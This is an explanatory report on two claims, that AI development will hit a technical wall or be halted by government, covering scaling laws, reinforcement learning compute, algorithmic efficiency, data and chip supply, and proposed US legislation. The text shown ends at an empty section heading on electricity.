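# Will AI development hit a technical wall or be halted by governments? Two different claims and how to tell them apart

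## What does each claim say?

Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will stop advancing rest on two different claims. Some forecasters expect a technical wall, a point after which more effort and money no longer bring substantially more capable AI, although nobody forbids the attempt. Others expect a government halt, a binding state measure that stops the training of more capable models. Writers often call either one a "slowdown". In WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the word means restraint by companies whose methods still work. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "progress slows" for a future in which the methods mature and yield less.

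### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Current frontier models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The developer feeds the network a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in the network's output.

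AI development takes data, chips, electricity, skilled staff and money. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and also describes the stages of AI development.

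Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict this data. With text, it does this by repeatedly guessing the next word. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it is the main reason a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

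Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any particular task. Developers then train it further, much of the time with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives positive feedback for a good output and negative feedback for a bad one. The feedback can come from people, or from a program when the output is easy to check, as with some mathematics and code. Developers also let models use more compute when responding, to work through intermediate steps before the final answer. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from these later techniques. An argument about pretraining alone therefore does not settle whether progress as a whole will stop.

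Finally, the developer joins the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and content filters, and puts it to use. It can release the model by selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can also keep the model for its own staff, in which case a law that covers only release would not apply. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score.

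### The two claims in their strongest form

In its strongest form, the wall claim is that there is a level of capability that no developer anywhere will substantially pass within the forecast period, however much it spends and even though the law allows it to try. Developers buy more compute because they expect better models, and they estimate the improvement with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. Progress could stall because models hardly improve even as developers keep adding compute and data. It could also stall because the inputs run out, so that more would still help but no developer can obtain more at any price.

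A wall of this kind has to stop methods nobody has invented yet as well as current ones. Hobbs and colleagues include this condition in their "progress stalls" scenario, where existing approaches run into fundamental limits and no innovation matches the transformer, the network design behind most of today's models. An argument that current methods will stall therefore supports only half of the wall claim.

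In its strongest form, the halt claim is that governments will ban the training of more capable frontier models, and enforce the ban, at a time when more inputs would still bring more capability. Those governments must together have authority over every developer able to train a frontier model. If one country bans training and developers in another continue, the frontier moves abroad and the halt is only local.

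A bill now before the US Congress is an example of such a measure. A legislator who was sure that AI would soon hit a technical wall would have little reason to write it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has set safety rules. According to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, "advanced" would begin at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a tenth of the 10²⁶ that the largest runs have probably passed. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system except to remove dangerous capabilities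 or disable it. The bill also calls for international agreements against developing superintelligence elsewhere, and it remains in committee, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports.

### Weaker claims that resemble them

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of input brings a smaller gain than the last. This alone does not amount to a wall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute adds points to a model's score. If the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the one before, the total never passes 20, and that is a wall. If they run 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10 divided by n, the total has no upper limit. It passes 20 after four tenfold increases, but passing 40 takes 31 of them, or 10³¹ times the original compute, which is far beyond any conceivable supply. Shrinking gains can therefore be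 harmless for a while and still end in a wall once the inputs run short, so a forecaster needs to know how fast the gains shrink.

A prediction of slower adoption is a claim about customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of medical diagnostic systems, which often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training after matching human accuracy in research settings. Conversely, in the OECD stall scenario, the best models stop improving while businesses keep finding uses for the ones they have. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* accordingly treats adoption and the pace of capability as separate uncertainties.

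Rules on release or use also fall short of a halt. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would let the federal government block models it considers unsafe. According to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*, a House draft would bar states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but leave them free to regulate how people use the technology. A developer barred from releasing a model can still train it, use it in-house and train a stronger one after it. But the developer may lose the revenue that would have paid for the next model, and a strict enough rule on release could lead to a loss of investment.

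Some proposals fall between the categories. The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. That power covers training itself but applies to individual companies, so it would amount to a government halt only if the secretary used it against every frontier developer.

### Five causes and a test for sorting them

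If no new model clearly beat the old ones for two years, at least five causes could explain it, and only three of them would support either claim. We can sort them by asking whether progress would resume if governments and developers lifted every legal and voluntary restriction tomorrow. We can then ask whether investors are still willing to fund the work, which separates a lack of funding from a technical wall.

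| Cause | What has happened | Would progress resume without the restrictions? | Would it resume if investors were willing again? | Claim it bears out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing returns | Developers add inputs and models hardly improve | No | No | Technical wall |
| Resource ceiling | Developers cannot get more of an input that they need | No | No | Technical wall |
| Loss of investment | Investors stop paying, though more inputs would still help | No | Yes | Neither |
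| Voluntary pause | A developer decides to stop or delay | Yes | No | Neither |
| Government halt | The state forbids the training of more capable models | Yes | No | Government halt |

Money appears in the table in two roles. If the next model costs more than any company or state could raise, money is a resource ceiling, like electricity. If investors could pay but have lost interest, the cause is loss of investment. The field went through long periods of reduced funding and interest, called AI winters, in about 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by James Lighthill led to the collapse of most AI research, and only a few universities continued it until the government began funding the field again in 1983. The British case was not a government halt, because the government stopped paying for research but did not forbid it.

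Voluntary pauses and government halts get the same answers in the table, but they differ in who can end them. A company can end its own pause whenever it likes. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described limits on its models' intelligence that would rise as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, no company could raise the limit on its own.

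Published scenarios tend to mix the causes. The "Plateau" scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, assumes a shortage of good training data, sharply diminishing returns, slow adoption by businesses and a collapse in funding partly caused by geopolitical tension. A reader who finds the scenario plausible could believe in any one of these and doubt the others. The OECD's stall scenario, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, could likewise come from diminishing returns, limited access to compute or other inputs, a large drop in investment, or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs.

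The test can show whether progress would resume, but it is little help in judging how soon. A company can restart a paused training run within days, whereas a data centre takes far longer to build. One cause can also lead to another. If investors left because they feared a ban, ending the ban would bring them back, so the test correctly identifies the law as the cause. A "no" does not fully rule out the law as a cause, because a ban and a technical obstacle can block progress at the same time. In that case it helps to also ask whether the law would still stop progress if the technical obstacle disappeared.

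### A refused permit and withheld text

When a local authority refuses a permit for a data centre, the developer can't install the chips it planned to put there. Whether the obstacle is a resource ceiling or a legal restriction depends on the reason for the refusal. If the region has spare electricity and the authority wants to keep it for households, the obstacle is legal, because the developer could build once the restriction was lifted. If the grid has no spare power, the chips would sit idle even with a permit. The same distinction applies to water. Hobbs and colleagues mention a data centre project in Chile that was temporarily halted over its water use, and they treat access to water and energy as partly a matter of policy, since governments have to weigh data centres against other uses. They add that newer designs need no fresh water supply, which would remove that obstacle without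 a change in the law.

A refused permit is a legal obstacle, but it is not a government halt, because the developer can build in another county or country. A national ban on construction comes closer. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* describes a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States until federal safeguards are in place. Developers could still use their existing data centres to train better models if their methods improved. Such a ban would be a government halt only if existing capacity were too small to train any more capable model.

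Copyright is a harder case, because the missing input exists but a private owner controls it. A law that forbids developers to train on a large body of text without the owners' consent could matter a great deal, since pretraining is particularly sensitive to policies on access to data, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Whether the law is the main obstacle depends on how much text it withholds. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion words and needs 100 trillion for its next model. If copyright withholds 90 trillion, the law is what stops training, because repealing the restriction would let it go ahead. If copyright withholds 1 trillion, repeal would still leave the developer 89 trillion short, so the obstacle is mostly a resource ceiling and only slightly legal. Owners may also be willing to sell, in which case the obstacle is the price.

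A binding measure would count as a government halt if it stopped the training of more capable models, whatever its purpose. A measure that only made training more expensive would not count. The same test applies to copyright law, even though legislators wrote it to protect authors.

### Both, either or neither

Neither claim implies the other or rules it out. AI development could hit a wall without any law restricting training, or governments could ban training while each increase in compute was still producing better models. It is also possible that neither happens and progress continues. Both claims could be true if a government stops training at one level of compute and the methods would have failed at a higher one. In that case, nobody may ever learn about the wall, because the ban prevents the training run that would have revealed it. If the wall came first, a later ban would have no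 further progress to stop.

The two claims are logically independent, but a forecaster cannot assume that the chance of one is unaffected by the other. Legislators may pass a ban if fast progress frightens them, or decide they don't need one if they see signs of a technical wall.

A technical wall would stop AI development in every country without any government having to act. A halt requires enforcement and agreement among rival governments, and the next legislature can repeal it. It can also create a compute overhang, in which unused capacity to train stronger models builds up during the restriction, so AI capabilities may jump suddenly when it ends. A government that relies on a wall will have no law ready if the wall never comes.

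A technical wall and a government halt would cause investors different losses. A wall would cut the value of further training everywhere, though existing models might earn money for longer because no better ones would replace them. A halt in one country could leave training profitable in another, and it might take effect on a date set by a parliament, with little connection to the technical trends investors can follow.

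Researchers would choose different problems depending on which claim is true. If current methods stop producing gains, they have reason to look for a different one. If governments halt development, a better method may be useless or illegal to apply above the threshold, and work on the safety of existing models becomes more promising for as long as the law allows it.

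## How does more computing power improve AI, and where could that stop?

Whether AI development will hit a technical wall depends on how much better a model gets when its developer uses more compute. The best measurements come from pretraining, where researchers have trained hundreds of models of different sizes and compared their loss, a measure of error. A model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.

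### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying an input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. They saw no sign of the curve flattening at the top of that range, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

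A developer with more compute can make the model larger, train it on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

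Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far the training algorithm moves the weights at each step. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than the same model would have reached on a schedule that ended at that point. Kaplan and colleagues also relied on smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the curve bends slightly as models grow.

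To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

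The ratio of 20 became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio suggests, because a smaller model costs less to run.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the final losses of their models:

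L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model would sometimes give the next token a low probability.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
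- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. B and β do for D what A and α do for N.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by 18%.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer who splits a tenfold increase evenly multiplies both N and D by the square root of 10, about 3.16. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives these losses:

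| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Loss with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

A hundred times Chinchilla's compute is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat less than the 10²⁶ that the largest runs have probably passed.

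Small differences in loss like these can go with large differences in ability. The same constants give Gopher a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on the exam with a loss only about 0.06 lower, a smaller reduction than the first tenfold increase in the table brings.

The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The team, who work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper by reading off the position and colour of each dot. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding had made the published constants worse. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter,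 which contradicts the ratio Hoffmann's team used. The new constants imply about 20, so the advice to grow size and data together still holds.

### Three meanings of "wall"

People often use "wall" to mean only diminishing returns. In the example, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, the next by 0.051, and one more would lower it by 0.036. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and brings about 70% of the gain. The curve had this shape from the start, so the shrinking gains are not a sign that something has gone wrong with the method.

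Other writers are thinking of the floor, E, which the loss in the formula never falls below, however much compute a developer uses. By the original constants, Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above E. Using 100 times the compute would halve that gap, and using a million times would still leave 0.03. By the refitted constants, Chinchilla was already within 0.16 of the floor. The two fits disagree so much that the original one puts a model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute slightly below the refitted floor. That difference is well within the refit's margin of error, so the exact value of E is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

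Even a precise value of E would only describe the limit on predicting one kind of text. A model that reached this limit would predict the next line of a proof or the result of an experiment as well as the preceding text allows, which could take a great deal of ability. Reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text, so E sets no limit on it.

Results worse than the curve predicts would be more serious. Suppose a developer trains the 700-billion-parameter model in the table, expects a loss of 1.81 and measures 1.86. According to the curve, a tenth of the compute should have been enough to reach 1.86, so the other nine tenths did not lower the loss. If several developers saw this at several model sizes, they would have good evidence of failing returns.

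A single disappointing run is easy to misread, though. The refitted constants predict a loss of 1.89, so the same 1.86 would be better than expected. Kaplan and colleagues also note that the constants depend on how the developer divides text into tokens, so an outsider cannot simply compare one company's loss with a formula fitted to another's. Extrapolation adds further error. In a comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error on one large set of training runs was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Some departures from the formulas are real, however. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mentions cases in which simple scaling laws break down.

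### Why the loss does not fix what a model can do

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text that researchers use for testing. But it scored lower than Gopher in some exam subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (39% against 43%). In college physics it scored higher, with 46% against 34%. Some of these subjects have only about a hundred questions, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the improvement was clearly uneven.

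A model's loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A model can lower its average by learning more names and turns of phrase without getting better at proofs. Conversely, a new skill that matters for one token in ten thousand hardly changes the average.

Many useful tasks also consist of a chain of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. In a hypothetical 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Someone who tested only the complete task would see almost no progress for a long while and then a sudden jump, although the underlying skill had improved smoothly. But if the model cannot do one of the steps at all, its score stays at zero however much it improves at the other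 19.

The same arithmetic explains why a minimum loss does not necessarily limit what a model can do. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If it errs on 0.5%, it has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task. Reliability per step can never exceed 100%, but each time the error rate halves, the length of task the model has an even chance of finishing doubles.

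Genewein and colleagues therefore think it is easier to forecast how much compute will grow than what it will achieve. They leave open whether capabilities will grow in proportion to compute or whether each further gain of the same size will require multiplying the compute. Knowing the loss of every future model would not answer that question.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now also spend large amounts of compute after pretraining, on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning when someone uses the model. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published charts showing that the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose steadily with each kind of compute.

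*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 paper by Toby Ord, compares how quickly the score rises with each kind of compute. Using 100 times more compute when the model is run raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

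Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Earlier researchers had estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used when running it. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as that, six instead of three, matching a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

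Ord argues that a model learns very little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it can compare each token it predicts with the correct one. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that a model can learn between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining.

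Reinforcement learning has improved AI with little extra compute so far only because developers started by using almost none for it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase might raise total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining alone. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord calculates that using a million times Grok 4's training compute would take five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before the gains that needed little extra compute ended.

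Longer reasoning has a different drawback in that it raises the cost of every use. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but if a model needs 30 times as many tokens to solve a problem, each solution costs about 30 times as much.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the main reply. It accepts that extra compute often improves results more when spent on running a model than on reinforcement learning, but it is cautious about the figure of 10,000 because Ord had to estimate his slopes from a handful of points on charts whose axes mostly lacked numbers. Better methods can also increase the gains from extra compute. In a study that Epoch AI cites, one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as another, though with far less compute than o1 and o3 used.

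Epoch AI also argues that the cost of each use falls quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. That December, a newer one needed about 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of roughly three in eight months. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 a year. It cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and can be brittle on other tasks.

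This reply is strong on what users will pay next year for today's abilities. It is weaker on whether developers can afford the next increase, because a price that falls after a model appears does not lower the cost of reaching a new level for the first time. The evidence on that question is poor on both sides. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning lacks prediction methods comparable to those for pretraining. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and fitted S-shaped curves that level off. This levelling off does not prove there is a wall, because a percentage score cannot rise above 100.

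Ord expects AI progress to slow rather than stop. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he predicts that the boost from added compute will weaken by about half, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so strong results in 2026 do not refute him. He writes that scaling could lose its practical value even if the scaling laws of pretraining continue to hold. He also allows that new uses of compute may keep arriving, which would make the long-run trend a series of stacked S-shaped curves. He adds that reinforcement learning works mainly where a program can check the answer, so benchmarks may overstate progress on other kinds of work.

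### How fast do methods improve?

Developers can also find better methods that improve performance with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it triples when the compute needed falls to a third. Estimates of its growth differ widely, partly because researchers hold different things fixed.

The lowest rates come from old and modest targets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a rate of about 3 times a year for matching the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. Studies of language models found similar or possibly higher rates, but over a shorter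 period and with more uncertainty.

Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of about 6 times a year, based on recent models' scores across many benchmarks. Better training data and reinforcement learning can raise these scores without reducing the computing power needed to reach GPT-2's loss, and developers may also have optimized their models for those benchmarks.

Some estimates of efficiency growth run as high as 16–60 times a year. These rates probably describe how fast small new models match the test scores of large older ones, which they can do partly by imitating a larger model's answers. A developer trying to pass the frontier has no stronger model to imitate, so efficiency there probably grows more slowly. The choice of rate matters because growth compounds. Over three years, efficiency would grow 27-fold at 3 times a year, 216-fold at 6, about 4,000-fold at 16 and 216,000-fold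 at 60.

Effective compute combines these gains with the growth of physical compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round the result down to 10. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example takes two years. If a chip shortage stopped the growth of physical compute, progress would slow but continue, because better algorithms alone would deliver the same increase in a little over four years at a factor of 3 a year, or about two and a half years at a factor of 6.

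That calculation assumes that efficiency would keep rising at the same pace without new hardware, which is doubtful. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute. Ideas may also become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady improvement has required more and more research effort.

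AI systems could supply some of that effort themselves. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or training compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and find that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% and think it has been rising. Below 15%, efficiency can still improve, but developers need more researchers or compute to keep up the pace.

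## Could data, chips, electricity or money run short?

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. To sustain that growth, developers need more data, chips, electricity and money every year, and a lasting shortage of any one of them would be a resource ceiling. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examines whether fourfold annual growth could last until the end of the decade. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2.

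The researchers estimated how much of each input a single developer could get by 2030, after competitors had taken their share:

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
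| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay while chips calculate and pass results to one another. It limits training because a model has to process its batches of data in sequence, and developers don't want a run to last so long that its methods are out of date by the end. It is the most distant of these limits.

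Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit, followed by chips. But its low estimate for electricity would allow a run only a tenth of that size.

The largest run known in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁶ that fourfold annual growth would have predicted. Developers publish little about their training compute, so there may have been larger runs since. Reaching the 2030 figure would take a 400-fold increase over Grok 4, which would happen by late 2029 at fourfold annual growth, or by early 2032 at 2.5-fold.

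### Data

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The largest training datasets known in 2024 held about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, the part search engines catalogue, contains around 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. The supply could be as low as 100 trillion if developers rely on existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion if they also obtain private data. Epoch AI's high estimate for the web alone, 2,000 trillion, comes from Villalobos and colleagues (2024).

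Demand grows much faster than this supply. If compute quadruples each year and developers split the increase evenly between model size and data, the number of tokens they need doubles each year. Epoch AI expected the web to grow by 50% by 2030. All the text on the indexed web would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the fourfold trend would reach around 2029. Text would run short sooner if developers trained small models on extra text, and later if they put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

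They could also train on images and video. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens of text, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. The conversion is very rough, with a plausible range of 2 to 290 tokens, and video may do little for a model's reasoning. Developers could also train on the same material repeatedly. The top of the data range in the table assumes ten passes.

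Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could expand the supply much further. It works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a developer can have a model write a thousand programs, test them, and train the next model on those that pass. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, matched or surpassed human experts at board games by learning only from games against itself.

Epoch AI made a rough estimate of the compute needed to train a model on data written by an older model that had a tenth of its training compute. Letting the older model reason step by step makes its output about as good as that of a model with ten times the training compute, but each token then takes ten times as much compute to produce. Generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that would delay the new model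 by six months.

That estimate assumes the synthetic data is good enough, which nobody had shown at the scale of frontier pretraining as of 2024. Models that learn too much from other models' output can stagnate or get worse, a problem called model collapse. Imperfect checks on synthetic data also let bad answers through, and beyond some point more compute no longer improves the data.

Genewein and colleagues think that experience from simulations and the real world may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, in which case a data shortage would also slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency. They suspect that better filtering of web text brings a one-time gain, but that developers may be able to keep expanding the data for later stages of training, partly with AI's help.

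For tasks whose results a program can check, developers can make up for a shortage of data by using more compute. For other tasks, good data could run short before 2030, and AI could improve more slowly at them.

### Chips

Analysts measure AI chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million of these. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could obtain at most about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be about 100 million.

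At the start of 2024 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of between 1.5 and 3.5 million Nvidia H100s. By January 2026 that had risen to more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

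The 2024 study projected that the number of chips made each year would grow by 30–100% annually and the speed of new chips by 44%. Together, these rates imply that the total computing power of each year's chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9-fold annually, and actual sales growth has been in the upper half of that range. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028, or in late 2030 if growth slows to 1.5-fold.

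Training runs cannot keep growing fourfold a year while the chip supply grows only 2.5-fold. Frontier developers can make up the difference for a while by using a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic used only 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Even if they took all of it, they could sustain fourfold growth for only about three years, and they would run into competition from other users well before then.

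Memory and packaging have been the hardest parts of production to expand. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory next to its processor, and packaging joins the two. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of Nvidia's processors, expected to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026 in advance. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This could reflect scarcity, or newer chips may contain more memory.

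The shortage is easier to see among users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, so paying customers faced usage limits and outages. The next month, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In November, Epoch AI still said demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

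Serving customers takes chips away from training. The 2024 study assumed that developers would keep about 80% of their compute for training. If they kept only 50%, the largest possible training run would shrink by a factor of 1.6, which is about four months of growth when compute grows fourfold a year. A surge in customers therefore delays the next model a little, and the revenue may pay for more chips later.

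Chipmakers can also divert production from other goods to AI chips. H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on their manufacturing process in 2024, whereas Apple took around 90% of the company's newest process in 2023. Nvidia could outbid phone makers for that capacity. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC used all its advanced lines for AI chips until 2030, with enough memory and packaging to match, they could support a training run of 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Building new factories takes much longer because it requires large investments and highly specialised workers.

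### Electricity

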